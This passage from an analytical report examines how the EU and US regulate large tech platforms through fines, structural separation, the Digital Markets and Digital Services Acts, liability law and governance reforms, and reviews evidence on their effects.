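These ceilings are high because they are based on a company's worldwide revenue, while the company usually profits from the breach only in the EU. But both laws require the European Commission, which enforces them against the largest firms, to set each fine according to how serious the breach was and how long it lasted, so most fines will fall well below the maximum. A 50 percent chance of a $500 million fine deters only breaches worth less than $250 million to the company.

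Delay also helps the company, because a practice that earns $3 billion a year brings in $15 billion over a five-year investigation, more than the largest fine under the Digital Services Act. The Commission can order the company to stop and then charge it up to 5 percent of its average daily revenue for each day it disobeys, about $28 million a day for Meta. These charges pressure the company to comply after the decision but do not recover what it earned before.

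Larger fines cannot fully make up for poor detection. If a firm has a 1 percent chance of being caught, a $20 billion fine has an expected cost of only $200 million. Audits, access to data and whistleblower protections therefore matter partly because they make violations more likely to be caught.

### Antitrust and structural separation

To win a monopolization case under American antitrust law, the government has to prove that a company has monopoly power in a defined market and that it gained or kept that power by shutting out rivals, not just by having a better product. A judge can then ban particular practices or make the company sell part of its business. The Justice Department, the FTC, the states and injured companies can all sue, and private plaintiffs who win can recover three times their losses.

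Such cases are slow and hard to win. The FTC sued Facebook, now Meta, in December 2020 to undo its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. A judge ruled against the agency in November 2025, finding that it had not proved Meta still held a monopoly.

Before chairing the FTC from 2021 to 2025, the legal scholar Lina Khan argued in *The Separation of Platforms and Commerce* (2019) for reviving structural separation, a legal ban on a firm owning both a platform and businesses that compete on it. The ban is meant to address conflicts of interest. Amazon, for example, runs a marketplace that other merchants depend on and also sells its own goods there.

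In a hypothetical case, Amazon earns a $3 commission when an independent merchant sells a lamp for $20, and $6 when it sells its own copy. It therefore earns $3 more for every customer it steers from the merchant's lamp to its own. Amazon also knows which lamps shoppers looked at and what price persuaded them to buy, so it can tell which one to copy. Khan calls the steering discrimination and the copying appropriation.

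After a separation, Amazon would earn the same $3 whoever made the lamp. A rule against favouring its own lamps would leave the $3 incentive in place, so a regulator would have to keep checking the rankings. Khan thinks such rules are especially hard to enforce inside companies whose business depends on combining data. When Google bought ITA, which supplied flight-search software to Google's rivals, the Justice Department made it keep those rivals' information behind an internal firewall. The public never learned whether the firewall worked.

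The idea has a long history in the United States. In 1906 Congress barred railways from carrying most goods they had produced themselves, because a railway with its own coal mine could disadvantage independent mines that needed its trains. Legislators and regulators later imposed separations on banks, television networks and telephone companies.

Khan describes two versions of separation. In the weaker one, Amazon could keep its own brands but would have to run them through an independent affiliate that the marketplace could not favour. She doubts this would work, because data could still leak between the affiliates. In the stronger one, the brands would need a different owner. Congress could write the ban into law and leave the details to an expert agency. The FTC could also try to make a rule under its existing powers, or a court could order a separation after an antitrust trial, which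 Khan considers the slowest and hardest route. The main sanction is that the company loses one of its businesses.

Separation may harm customers. When two companies each add a profit margin, the final price can be higher than if one company did both jobs, and products often work better together when one firm designs them. Regulators would also have to decide what counts as part of a platform, since a phone maker, for example, could reasonably argue that a camera app is part of the phone.

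Khan accepts these costs. She would apply the ban only to platforms that businesses cannot realistically avoid, and only to activities that compete with those businesses. A regulator could draw the boundary by asking whether customers want to choose the two products separately, and would review the answer every two or three years. She also argues that outside companies are more likely to produce radical inventions, so their extra innovation could make up for less innovation by the platform. This is plausible but will vary by market, and Khan acknowledges that closer study might justify separation in relatively few cases.

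Antitrust action can also make a monopoly share its technology without breaking up the company. In Digital Planet's *Big Tech’s Stranglehold on Artificial Intelligence Must Be Regulated*, Bhaskar Chakravorti of Tufts University cites the government's 1956 settlement with the Bell System, which ran the national telephone monopoly. The settlement left Bell intact but required its laboratories to license all their patents to other businesses for free. Chakravorti credits it with a burst of innovation in several industries.

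### Duties that apply before anyone proves harm

The Digital Markets Act sets rules in advance for any company that meets its size thresholds, so the European Commission does not have to prove that a practice hurt competition. The Act presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it meets two conditions. First, the company must have had EU revenue of at least €7.5 billion in each of the past three years or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last one. Second, it must offer a service in at least three member states, and that service must have had at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users in the EU for three years. A company that meets both conditions can still argue that it is an exception. Once the Commission designates a company as a gatekeeper and lists its services, the company has six months to comply and must demonstrate that it does.

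Some of the duties deal with the conflict that worries Khan. A gatekeeper may not rank its own products above similar ones from other companies, or use its business customers' private data to compete with them. Other duties make it easier to avoid the gatekeeper. It must let people install apps from outside its app store and remove most preinstalled apps, and it must let merchants offer lower prices elsewhere. Google, as a gatekeeper in search, must share anonymised search data with rival search engines on fair terms.

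If the Commission issues three decisions against a gatekeeper within eight years, it can open an investigation into systematic non-compliance. If it finds such non-compliance and also finds that the company has kept or strengthened its position, it may impose structural remedies, which could include a sale, or temporarily bar the company from buying related businesses. In Europe, a break-up is a last resort for a company that keeps breaking the rules, whereas Khan would separate some businesses before any violation.

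Large platforms object that fixed rules slow innovation. According to *Decoding Europe's Digital Regulatory Framework*, they point to features that reach Europe later than other regions and say that Europeans get a second-class service. Delays do harm users, but the company decides when to launch and may also be using the delay to argue against the law. The act is somewhat flexible, because the Commission can specify what a particular gatekeeper must do, or suspend a duty if exceptional events outside the company's control mean that complying would threaten its survival in the EU. But the Commission can't easily drop a rule just because it works poorly.

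### Leaving without losing one's friends

Two tools would make it easier to leave a network that one's friends still use. Data portability lets users take a copy of their photographs, contacts and messages to another service. Interoperability makes rival services connect, so that someone who has left can still talk to those who stayed. A person with 100 friends on WhatsApp gains little from an exported contact list if all 100 remain there. If they can reach those friends from another app, they can switch without persuading anyone else to move.

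The Digital Markets Act requires both data portability and interoperability, within limits. Gatekeepers must give users free and continuous access to their data in real time, or pass the data to another company that the user has authorised. When a smaller messaging service asks to connect, a gatekeeper's messaging service normally has three months to connect it. The requirement covers one-to-one texts, pictures and files first, then group chats within two years of the gatekeeper's designation and voice and video calls within four. The messaging rules do not cover social media feeds, so they do not let someone leave Instagram and keep following their friends' posts from elsewhere.

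*Essential Platforms* (Guggenberger, 2020) proposes a remedy in two stages. Courts and regulators would first stop platforms from favouring their own products. Once a platform has had time to earn back its investment, they would force it to interoperate with rivals. The delay resembles a patent, which rewards an inventor with a monopoly for a limited time.

The most serious worry about interoperability is security. Cambridge Analytica obtained Facebook users' data through an outside app that Facebook had allowed to connect, and every new connection is another way for data to leak. The European rules require the same level of encryption across connected messaging services and let companies exchange only the personal data that the connection strictly needs. Gatekeepers may also take necessary and proportionate security measures, but must justify them. Since a company might use security as an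 excuse, the regulator needs engineers who can tell whether the danger is real.

Even perfect interoperability helps only if users want to leave their current network and have a better one to join. It might give a less addictive network a chance to grow, but users could equally move to one that is better at holding their attention.

### Making companies look for harm

The Digital Services Act addresses harmful feeds by requiring very large platforms and search engines to look for the risks their services create and reduce them, without dictating how Instagram ranks posts. These duties apply once the Commission has designated a service as very large, which requires at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The companies that run these services must assess systemic risks every year, and also before launching a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks.

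The assessment covers illegal content, fundamental rights, elections and public debate, public security, public health, gender-based violence, child protection, and serious harm to people's physical or mental wellbeing. The company must consider how its recommendation algorithms, advertising systems and use of data affect each of these, and keep the supporting documents for at least three years. It must then take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks it finds.

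The European law addresses the information failures that American lawsuits have alleged. It requires a company to assess foreseeable effects as well as those it has already measured, which makes a lack of data a weaker excuse. Zuckerberg allegedly gave a lack of data as one of his reasons for keeping cosmetic-surgery filters.

An investigation of scam advertisements illustrates the duties in practice. In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), published on 3 December, the European Commission said that millions of deceptive advertisements had appeared on Facebook and Instagram and that people in the EU had seen them billions of times. It thought that Meta had failed to analyse common tactics, such as fake videos of public figures recommending investments. Meta had identified the risk, but it stayed much the same through the company's first four annual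 reports. The Commission suggested that Meta verify its advertisers' identities, train its human reviewers better and exchange warnings with banks. These findings are preliminary, and Meta can still reply before any decision on a fine.

Companies assess themselves, so the act adds outside checks. An independent auditor examines each company at least once a year, at the company's expense, and gives a verdict of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". The auditor must not have sold the company other services related to the audited matters in the previous year, and its fee may not depend on the result. If the verdict is anything other than "positive", the company has a month from receiving the auditor's recommendations to say how it will carry them out or justify refusing. The auditor still depends on a client for its fee, a problem financial auditing has never fully solved.

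Researchers provide a check that the company doesn't pay for. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) sets out the detailed procedure, and its *New measures unlock access to data from largest online platforms* (2025) announced that applications could begin on 29 October 2025. A researcher applies to the regulator in the country where the platform has its European base, which for Meta is Ireland. If the regulator approves, it sends the platform a request. The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes, but only on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that sharing it would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. If it asks for changes, it must also propose another way to provide what the researcher needs. According to Digital Watch's *EU advances DSA researcher access with platform roundtable*, regulators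 have since met platforms to support the first requests.

This could help researchers compare whole regions over several years, as the study of extremism requires. It gives them data, but they still cannot make a platform randomly assign users to different feeds.

Critics say the risk duties are too vague. *Governing platforms through corporate risk management* (Griffin, 2025) describes the protected values as vaguely defined and contestable, and the scope of the duties as incredibly broad. Two companies could honestly disagree about what counts as a harmful effect on public debate, and a company that defines a risk narrowly has less to fix. But legislators could not have listed every harmful feature in advance, and a law that named only the endless feed would miss whatever replaced it. That is a good reason for broad wording about fraud or danger to children, where people largely agree on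 what harm is, but a weaker reason for broad wording about political harm.

### Limits on tracking and targeted advertising

Some reformers would change how platforms earn money. A company that tracks people across websites can charge more for advertising because it can predict what each person will buy. This gives it a reason to collect as much data as possible, and many of the people it tracks never meaningfully agreed to this.

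European law already restricts how platforms use personal data. Under the Digital Markets Act, Meta needs a user's consent before it combines their Instagram and Facebook data, and if the user refuses, it must wait a year before asking again. The Digital Services Act bans platforms from targeting advertisements with profiles based on sensitive data such as health, religion or political opinions. It also bans advertising based on any profile of the user when the platform is reasonably certain that the user is a child. Platforms do not have to collect extra data to find out who is a child, which protects privacy but means they may still target children they have not identified.

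American legislators proposed going further in the Banning Surveillance Advertising Act of 2022, which would have banned most ad targeting based on personal data. Advertisers could still have matched ads to the content of a page, for example by placing an ad for running shoes beside an article on marathons. The FTC, the states and individuals could have enforced the ban, but the bill didn't pass.

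Targeted advertising helps small businesses find customers, and its revenue pays for services that users get for free. A ban could lead to more advertisements or to subscription fees that poorer users can't afford. Supporters of a ban reply that newspapers and television relied for decades on advertising that did not track anyone. That is true, but they also charged for copies or had few competitors, so we can't use the comparison to estimate how much Facebook would lose.

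A limit on data would also have only a limited effect on addictive design. If, for example, a platform earns $10 per thousand views from targeted advertising and $6 from untargeted advertising, a feature that produces a thousand extra views would be worth 40 percent less after a ban on targeting. The company would still gain by keeping people scrolling, so the limit would mainly protect privacy.

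### Liability for harmful design

Liability law makes a manufacturer pay when its careless design injures someone. The injured person must show that the company owed them a duty of care, that it fell short of that duty (usually because a safer design was practical), and that this caused the injury. Lawyers have now applied the same law to apps. Individuals, school districts and state attorneys general enforce it by suing, and courts can award money or order changes, as they did in Los Angeles and New Mexico in 2026. The company then pays for some of the harm that others would otherwise bear.

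In the United States, plaintiffs first have to overcome Section 230. Its main provision stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, applies this protection only when the defendant runs an interactive online service, the claim treats the defendant as a publisher or speaker, and the information came from someone else.

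In most design cases, plaintiffs dispute the second condition. The leading case, *Lemmon v. Snap*, concerned a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed. The parents of two young men who died in a car crash alleged that Snap knew many users believed the app would reward them for reaching 100 miles per hour. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit let the case proceed. Snap could have removed the filter without checking or deleting users' posts, so the parents were suing it as the maker of a product. Lawyers make the same argument about autoplay and endless feeds.

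Plaintiffs can also sue a company over its own statements. If Meta tells parents that Instagram is safe when its own researchers have found otherwise, Section 230 does not apply because the misleading statement is Meta's. State attorneys general often rely on this kind of claim.

A bolder argument is that recommendations are the platform's own speech. A ten-year-old girl died after TikTok recommended videos of a "blackout challenge", in which people choke themselves until they pass out. In 2024 another appeals court, the Third Circuit, held that TikTok's choice of videos for her was its own expression, so Section 230 didn't protect it. In 2025 the Fourth Circuit reached the opposite conclusion about Facebook's algorithm, reasoning that arranging other people's posts is what publishers do.

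Platforms answer that design and content cannot be separated, because an endless feed keeps users up only if the posts interest them. This is true psychologically, and it makes causation harder to prove, but the legal test is what the company would have had to do to avoid the harm. A pause after an hour of scrolling would work the same way whatever the posts said, whereas a duty to remove videos about dieting would depend on their content.

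Liability also has practical weaknesses. A company may learn that a design is unacceptable only after a jury says so, and the next jury may disagree. Small harms to many people seldom reach court. If a feature costs ten million people $20 each, the total is $200 million, but none of them has much reason to hire a lawyer. Defenders of liability usually reply that makers of cars and medicines live with the same uncertainty, and that a legislature can set a clear standard. Lawsuits also reveal internal documents, as the cases against Meta did, and lawmakers can use these to write better rules.

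### The free speech objection

Dubhashi and Lappin were too quick to dismiss the claim that regulation would curb free speech. A government that can tell platforms which posts to remove can use that power against its critics. Even an honest government can cause platforms to remove too much. If a company faces a $10,000 fine for each illegal post it leaves up, a post with a 1 percent chance of being illegal has an expected penalty of $100. The advertising beside it may earn only a few cents, so the company will delete the post even though it is 99 percent likely to be lawful.

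The Digital Services Act is meant to deter platforms from wrongly removing posts. A platform generally has to tell a user why it removed a post, accept free appeals for at least six months and have qualified staff supervise the outcome. The user can also take the dispute to an independent body. If the user wins, the platform pays the fees, but the body cannot force it to restore the post. These protections help users who care enough to appeal, but many users will not do so.

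An important distinction is whether a rule concerns content or design. A useful test is whether the company's duty would change if every post on the platform were replaced with a different one. A block on notifications after midnight would apply regardless of what the posts said, while a ban on recommending posts that praise extreme dieting would require someone to judge what each post says. Rules on ranking can fall in between, because a ban on ranking posts by predicted clicks ignores their meaning but still affects which ones people see.

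American courts draw a similar line under the First Amendment, which restricts governments, not private companies. If a law targets speech because of its content, the government usually has to show that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it. Few laws survive this test. In 2011 the Supreme Court used it to strike down California's ban on selling violent video games to children. A law that applies regardless of content faces an easier test. It must serve an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. In January 2025 the Court upheld a law that made TikTok's Chinese owner sell the app or leave the American market, finding that the law would pass this easier test.

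Feeds are harder to classify. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that a platform expresses itself when it selects and orders posts according to its own standards, much as a newspaper editor does. States therefore cannot make it carry more or fewer conservative posts to achieve a balance they prefer. But the Court left open whether the same protection covers an algorithm that responds only to users' behaviour. Because such an algorithm expresses no editorial view, legislators have some room to regulate feeds built purely to hold attention.

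Platforms argue that the feed is their own speech when a legislature tries to regulate it, but that it is other people's speech when an injured user sues. In a case against TikTok, the Third Circuit used the first argument to reject the second. If the Supreme Court agrees, platforms will have stronger protection from legislatures and weaker protection from plaintiffs, though they could still argue that the First Amendment limits what a jury may punish.

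Antitrust law is the tool safest from constitutional challenge, because the Supreme Court held in 1945 that it applies to news organisations too. European-style risk assessments are much less safe. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked part of a California law that required companies to report on and reduce the risk of children seeing harmful material, because it made companies give opinions about speech. Limits on data may also be vulnerable, because in 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law restricting the use of doctors' prescription records for marketing.

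Courts can block even small design rules. In September 2025, the Ninth Circuit let most of California's law on addictive feeds for children stand but blocked a requirement to hide like counts by default, because the requirement singled out one kind of content. In its settlement with the states, Meta has since agreed to hide like counts for teenagers. A settlement can include terms that a legislature could not impose, because the company consents to them.

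Supporters of regulation often reply that unelected platforms already decide what billions of people see. This is a fair complaint about private power, but it doesn't make government control of content safe. It is better to choose tools that don't regulate content. Separation, interoperability, time limits and access to data meet that standard much more easily than rules on disinformation do, which is a problem for Dubhashi and Lappin because disinformation was one of their main concerns.

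### Reforms inside the company

The remaining proposals change who has authority and information within a firm. In 2018, the Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds and other large shareholders, asked American stock exchanges to limit how long newly listed companies could keep dual-class shares. A company would have to give all its shares equal votes within seven years of listing unless its shareholders agreed to an extension. The exchanges would enforce the rule by refusing to list companies that did not accept it.

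Facebook listed its shares in 2012, so under such a rule Zuckerberg's extra votes would have expired in 2019, a year before he allegedly rejected the ban on cosmetic-surgery filters. He would have kept about 13 percent of the votes, and other shareholders could have overruled him. However, the proposal was for new companies and would not have affected Facebook's existing shares.

An expiry date would still protect founders from impatient investors for seven years, and founders could ask for more time if their projects were going well. But the Prime case against Amazon suggests that equal votes do not make shareholders want a safer product.

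Personal liability rules penalize individual executives. Even when a company pays a large fine, its shareholders bear most of the cost, and the manager who approved the breach may lose almost nothing and keep a bonus. Since 2002, American law has required chief executives to certify their companies' financial reports, and those who knowingly certify false ones can go to prison. Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 lets prosecutors charge a named senior manager who fails to take reasonable steps to ensure the company answers the regulator's demands for information.

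If managers can be punished personally, they might avoid learning about dangers, and capable people might refuse the job. It may also be unfair to blame one person for a product that hundreds of employees worked on. These objections are strongest against a law that punishes managers because harm occurred, and much weaker against one that punishes lying to a regulator or ignoring its questions, which a manager can easily avoid doing. The Digital Markets Act uses a milder measure to keep executives informed. It requires each gatekeeper to have an independent head of compliance who reports directly to the company's top management body and can't be dismissed without that body's approval.

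Whistleblowers make violations easier to detect. If protection and rewards raise the chance of a $2 billion fine from 5 to 15 percent, the expected penalty grows from $100 million to $300 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission already pays informants 10 to 30 percent of what it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. Its programme covers only breaches of securities law, so Frances Haugen had to argue in her complaints that Facebook had misled its investors. An employee who knows only that a lawful product hurts children could not use the programme.

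Reformers want to protect whistleblowers who report serious danger to the public, even when the conduct breaks no specific law. The European Union has taken a smaller step by extending its general whistleblower law to reports of Digital Markets Act breaches. Companies worry that whistleblowers will expose trade secrets or leak selectively. The second worry is reasonable, since Haugen alone chose which documents the public saw. A protected channel to a regulator addresses much of both concerns, because the regulator can keep trade secrets confidential and demand the documents the whistleblower left out.

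## What has happened where such rules are in force

The Digital Markets Act's duties have applied to the first gatekeepers since March 2024. The largest platforms have filed risk assessments under the Digital Services Act since 2023, and Europe's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), took effect in May 2018. In the United States, judges have twice ruled since 2024 that Google held illegal monopolies. So far these laws and cases have changed menus, contracts and app-store rules but have changed feeds much less, and most of the changes took years.

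### Fines, and what the companies did next

The European Commission issued its first fines under the Digital Markets Act in April 2025, of €500 million for Apple and €200 million for Meta. Apple had stopped app developers from freely telling customers about cheaper offers outside its App Store. Meta had made Europeans choose between letting it combine their personal data and paying for ad-free versions of Facebook and Instagram. Both companies appealed.

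Google's first penalty under the act followed in July 2026. The European Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026) attributes €460 million of the fine to Google giving its own shopping, hotel, transport and sports results more prominence than similar services from other companies. The other €430 million was for restricting app developers who wanted to send customers to cheaper offers outside its Play store.

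Alphabet, Google's parent, took in roughly $400 billion in 2025, so a fine of €890 million (about $1 billion) is less than a day's revenue. It is about 2.5 percent of the largest fine the act allowed for a first breach. The fines on Apple and Meta were below 2 percent of their maximums.

The Commission had already fined Google €2.4 billion in 2017 under ordinary competition law for favouring its own shopping service, but nine years later it was still objecting to how Google displayed shopping results. Security Affairs' *Google Fined €890M Under EU Digital Markets Act* puts the company's EU competition fines at €10.38 billion over nearly two decades, which is about 11 days of Alphabet's current revenue.

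The orders that came with the fines have had more effect. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026), a review of the act's first two years, reports that since January 2026 Meta has let Europeans choose less personalised advertising without paying. Google had already begun testing a new layout for hotels, flights and shopping when the Commission fined it, and the Commission called this "substantial progress". Apple was rewriting its rules on outside offers, but in April 2026 officials had not yet decided whether the new rules complied.

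In one case, an investigation was enough to get a company to change its product. In March 2024 the European Commission began examining how Apple let iPhone users pick a browser. It closed the case 13 months later without a fine because Apple had redesigned the browser choice screen.

Apple also made it easier to install rival app stores while under investigation. Epic Games, which runs one of those stores and has fought Apple in court for years, reported that 65 percent of people who started installing its store on an iPhone gave up. In July 2025, three months after the Commission's preliminary finding against it, Apple changed the process, and the share who gave up fell to 25 percent. Epic is an interested party, but its figures directly measure something the law was meant to change.

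### Did people choose differently?

Small browser companies reported large gains as soon as phones began showing Europeans a choice of browsers. BusinessLIVE's *EU tech law leads to surge in independent browsers* (2024) reports that Cyprus-based Aloha said its EU users rose 250 percent in March 2024. The Commission's review describes the same figure as a rise in new users, which could mean the total grew much more slowly.

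A percentage increase in a browser's users after a law takes effect is hard to interpret, even when it is clearly defined. A browser that grows 250 percent from 10,000 users gains 25,000, while one with 10 million users gains 100,000 by growing 1 percent. A before-and-after comparison also includes the effects of everything else that happened that month, such as an advertising campaign or a burst of news coverage. And companies that gained users have more reason to publish their numbers than companies that didn't.

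Akesson, Amlani and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Choice Screens on Mobile Browser Usage*, used a better design. They compared weekly use of the Firefox browser in the 27 EU countries with use in 43 other countries from 2022 to 2025. As in the study of Facebook's arrival at colleges, the comparison group removes growth that would have happened anyway. From 15 months after the choice screens began, Firefox use in the EU was 113 percent higher on Apple's phones and tablets than it would otherwise have been, but only 12 percent higher on Android devices. (The model works in logarithms. The Apple estimate was 0.758, and e^0.758 is about 2.13, or 113 percent more.)

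Apple showed the screen to people who already owned an iPhone, while Google showed it mainly on new devices. In one survey, 36 percent of smartphone users planned to buy a new phone within a year. If only those people saw the screen, a 12 percent rise overall means a rise of about 33 percent among them. Samsung phones account for about half of Android use, and some never showed the screen because Chrome was not their default browser. If no Samsung phone showed it, the rise among people who saw it was about 68 percent. The same legal duty therefore had a much weaker effect where the company showed the screen to fewer people.

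Mozilla, which makes Firefox, supplied the data and employs two of the paper's authors. The data cover only Firefox, so they don't show whether its new users came from Safari and Chrome or from another small rival. Firefox also started from a low base. It averaged about 870,000 daily users on Apple devices across the EU over the four years, in a population of 450 million. The study is good evidence that a well-designed screen changes what people use, but not that Apple or Google has lost much of its power.

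A change to Google Maps did not move users to rival services. In early 2024, Google stopped making the map in its desktop search results clickable for Europeans, to avoid favouring its own service. *Is Competition Only One Click Away?* (Pape and Rossi, 2026) compared 25 EU countries with 27 others. Searches for "maps" and "Google Maps" rose by more than 21 percent, but total visits to Google Maps did not measurably change, and Bing Maps and the other rivals gained nothing. People took an extra step to reach the service they already used. Unlike the browser screen, which listed alternatives, the new search page only removed a link.

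Results for the act's other duties are mixed:

- **Personal data.** At some gatekeepers, more than 45 percent of users refuse to let the company combine their data across services, and in some situations up to 90 percent do. Many people evidently wanted this choice.
- **Messaging.** Two start-ups, BirdyChat and Haiket, connected to WhatsApp in November 2025, 20 months after the duty began. Larger messaging services have expressed interest but not connected.
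- **Search data.** Google offered to license anonymised search data to rival search engines. Hardly any took it up, and in January 2026 the Commission opened proceedings to specify what Google must provide.
- **Phone features.** Between May and December 2025, Apple received 102 requests from other companies for access to features of its devices. By its 2026 report it had released solutions for 22 requests. Google had received 57 public requests and had released nothing in response.

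In the search data case, Google had a compliance programme and a product to offer, but competition did not change. Judging the rules by how many duties firms formally meet could therefore mislead, because this case would count as a success.

Some changes also hurt businesses that the act was supposed to help. Trade associations told the Commission that after Google redesigned its results, small hotels and restaurants lost 20 to 30 percent of their web traffic or direct sales, and some retailers lost 40 to 50 percent of their unpaid search traffic. They said that comparison sites had gained the visibility these businesses lost. Booking.com, one of the largest comparison sites, belongs to a gatekeeper. The associations reported these losses themselves and had no comparison group, so the numbers may be too high. But the conflict is real, because space at the top of a search page is limited and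 any that a rule takes from Google has to go to someone else.

The Commission says it also has evidence that gatekeepers dropped plans they thought would break the law. If they did, the act has prevented harm that studies of users cannot detect. However, outsiders cannot check the claim, and the Commission has an interest in believing it.

### Does regulation hold back innovation?

Google responded to the July fine by saying that the act makes its products worse. Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, said the law forces the company "to strip away real-time search features Europeans love", such as instant hotel prices, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Pape and Rossi's study gives this some support. Europeans lost a convenient link to Google Maps, and competition did not increase to make up for it.

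Companies have also released features late in Europe. Apple held back iPhone Mirroring, which lets people use their phone from a Mac, and blamed the Digital Markets Act's interoperability rules. If Apple's computers can control an iPhone, rivals may demand the same access for theirs, which Apple says would endanger users' privacy. Euronews' *The EU's Digital Markets Act* (June 2026) reported that a delay to Siri AI had turned the law from a subject for specialists into a consumer issue.

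Google's AI Overviews, the written summaries above its search results, reached the EU in March 2025, about ten months after the United States. AI Mode, a chatbot version of search, arrived in October 2025, about five months after the United States. These delays disadvantaged Europeans, but the Digital Markets Act may not account for all of them. Google also has to comply with other European laws and support many languages, and it often launches in the United States first.

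The act has also led to new features. Apple and Google built a tool for moving messages, photographs and passwords between iPhones and Android phones. Apple opened its pairing system to other companies' headphones and watches, and now lets independent apps work as proper alarm clocks. Nobody has put a value on both the delayed features and the new ones, so claims that the act has raised or lowered innovation overall are guesses.

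The GDPR has been in force for longer, and the evidence on it is worse for regulators. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in the Google Play store from 2016 to 2019. After the law took effect, about a third of the available apps disappeared, and the number of new apps each quarter fell by half.

Many of the missing apps probably had few users, but the economists reply that nobody can predict which new app will succeed. To illustrate with invented numbers, if one new app in 1,000 becomes popular and launches fall from 200,000 to 100,000, the public loses 100 popular apps, unless developers can tell in advance which ideas are weak and drop only those.

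Developers usually offer the same app worldwide, so the study had no clean comparison group of apps untouched by the GDPR. In the same year, Google also began requiring apps in its store to support newer versions of Android, which may have pushed out some neglected ones. The fall is so large that the GDPR probably caused part of it, but "a third" is an uncertain estimate of its effect.

*Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked which outside companies more than 27,000 websites used for services such as advertising and measuring visits. In the week after the GDPR took effect, the websites used 15 percent fewer of these companies for European visitors, which is a gain for privacy. But they were more likely to keep the biggest ones, and Google and Facebook gained relative to the rest. A standard index of market concentration rose by 17 percent.

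That index adds up the squares of companies' market shares, so it rises when the largest company takes market share from a smaller one. If three companies have 50, 30 and 20 percent of a market, the index is 2,500 + 900 + 400 = 3,800. If the smallest loses 5 percentage points to the largest, the index becomes 3,025 + 900 + 225 = 4,150, which is 9 percent higher. The overall rise that the researchers measured had faded by the end of 2018, but the rise among advertising companies persisted.

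These two studies support the innovation objection to a law that applies to companies of every size. Under the GDPR, a two-person company has to understand the same law as Google without a legal team like Google's. The studies are weaker evidence against the Digital Markets Act, which places duties on seven very large firms and was meant to help small ones. They also suggest that privacy rules and competition rules can work against each other, since a website owner worried about fines may feel safest with a large, familiar supplier.

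### Four risk reports and an unchanged risk

The Digital Services Act addresses the harms that most concern Dubhashi and Lappin, but its enforcement has been slower. On 10 July 2026, after about 26 months, the European Commission preliminarily found the design of Instagram and Facebook addictive. In *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026), the Commission explains that Meta had not properly considered how autoplay, endless scrolling and highly personalised recommendations encourage compulsive use. It also found that Meta had disregarded information about how long children used the apps at night, and that users could easily dismiss the tools for limiting their time.

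The Commission thinks Meta should turn off autoplay and endless scrolling by default, add effective breaks and make recommendations depend less on engagement. These changes go further than Meta's American settlement over teenagers because they would affect adults' feeds too. For now, Meta does not have to make any of them. The Commission had reached a similar preliminary finding against TikTok in February, according to Slaughter and May's *Meta joins TikTok in the Commission's crosshairs over addictive design* (2026).

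A court may overturn the finding. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) calls its legal basis contestable and describes the finding as better understood as strategic and symbolic. The act requires companies to reduce risks to wellbeing but never mentions endless scrolling, so the Commission has to show both that the feature creates such a risk and that Meta's own remedies are inadequate. The experiments on leaving Facebook and Instagram would help the Commission only a little, because they tested whole apps rather than single features.

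The harm in the scam advertising case is easier to identify. The European Commission's preliminary finding about Meta's first four annual reports shows how a company can report a risk every year without reducing it.

For example, suppose a company's users see a billion scam advertisements in a year. The company adds a filter that blocks 20 percent of them, but scammers increase their output by 25 percent. The next year, users see 1 billion × 1.25 × 0.8 = 1 billion. If this happens every year, the company can truthfully list a new safety measure in each report while users are no safer. The rules require the company to assess the risk, which produces a document. They also require it to reduce the risk, but how strictly that requirement applies depends on enforcement.

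A platform can act against scams and still see no drop in risk, because criminals adapt. The Commission's case therefore depends on specific measures that it says Meta failed to take. It says Meta did not introduce or adapt ways to detect fake accounts that post large numbers of scam advertisements, often automatically, and gave users no adequate way to report scams. Irish, Czech and Austrian regulators had passed on complaints.

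The Commission opened this case in April 2024 and reached its preliminary finding on 3 December 2026, about 31 months later. Meta had filed only one annual report when the case began and filed the other three during the investigation. The Commission could have compared the second report with the first in the autumn of 2024.

The first fine under the Digital Services Act, €120 million for X in December 2025, came about 17 months after the preliminary finding in that case. At that pace, the final decision on scam advertisements would come in May 2028, four years after the case opened.

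The Commission has acted much faster when it could stop a new product. In April 2024 TikTok launched TikTok Lite in France and Spain, an app that rewarded people for watching videos with points they could exchange for vouchers. The Commission opened a case and threatened to suspend the rewards. TikTok paused them within days and made a binding commitment in August to withdraw them from the EU, about three and a half months after the case opened. TikTok had little to lose because the programme was new and small, while endless scrolling is central to Meta's business.

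### American antitrust cases

The Justice Department sued Google over search in October 2020. Nearly four years later, Judge Amit Mehta of the US District Court for the District of Columbia ruled that Google had illegally protected its monopoly by paying phone makers and browser companies billions of dollars to make it their default search engine. He issued his decision on remedies, *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), in September 2025.

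Mehta banned exclusive contracts and limited default deals to one year at a time. Google must share some of its search data with qualified competitors and supply them with search results and advertisements while they build their own technology. The judgment lasts six years. He refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser because Google had not used Chrome to impose the illegal restraints. He also let Google keep paying for default positions, because ending the payments could cripple some of the companies that receive them.

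No witness at the first trial described generative AI, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, as a near-term threat to search engines, but the first witness at the remedies hearing did. Mehta responded by extending the ban on exclusive deals to Google's Gemini app, so that Google could not buy the same advantage for its chatbot. But he also thought AI companies were better placed to challenge Google than any traditional search company had been in decades, which made him less willing to impose harsher remedies.

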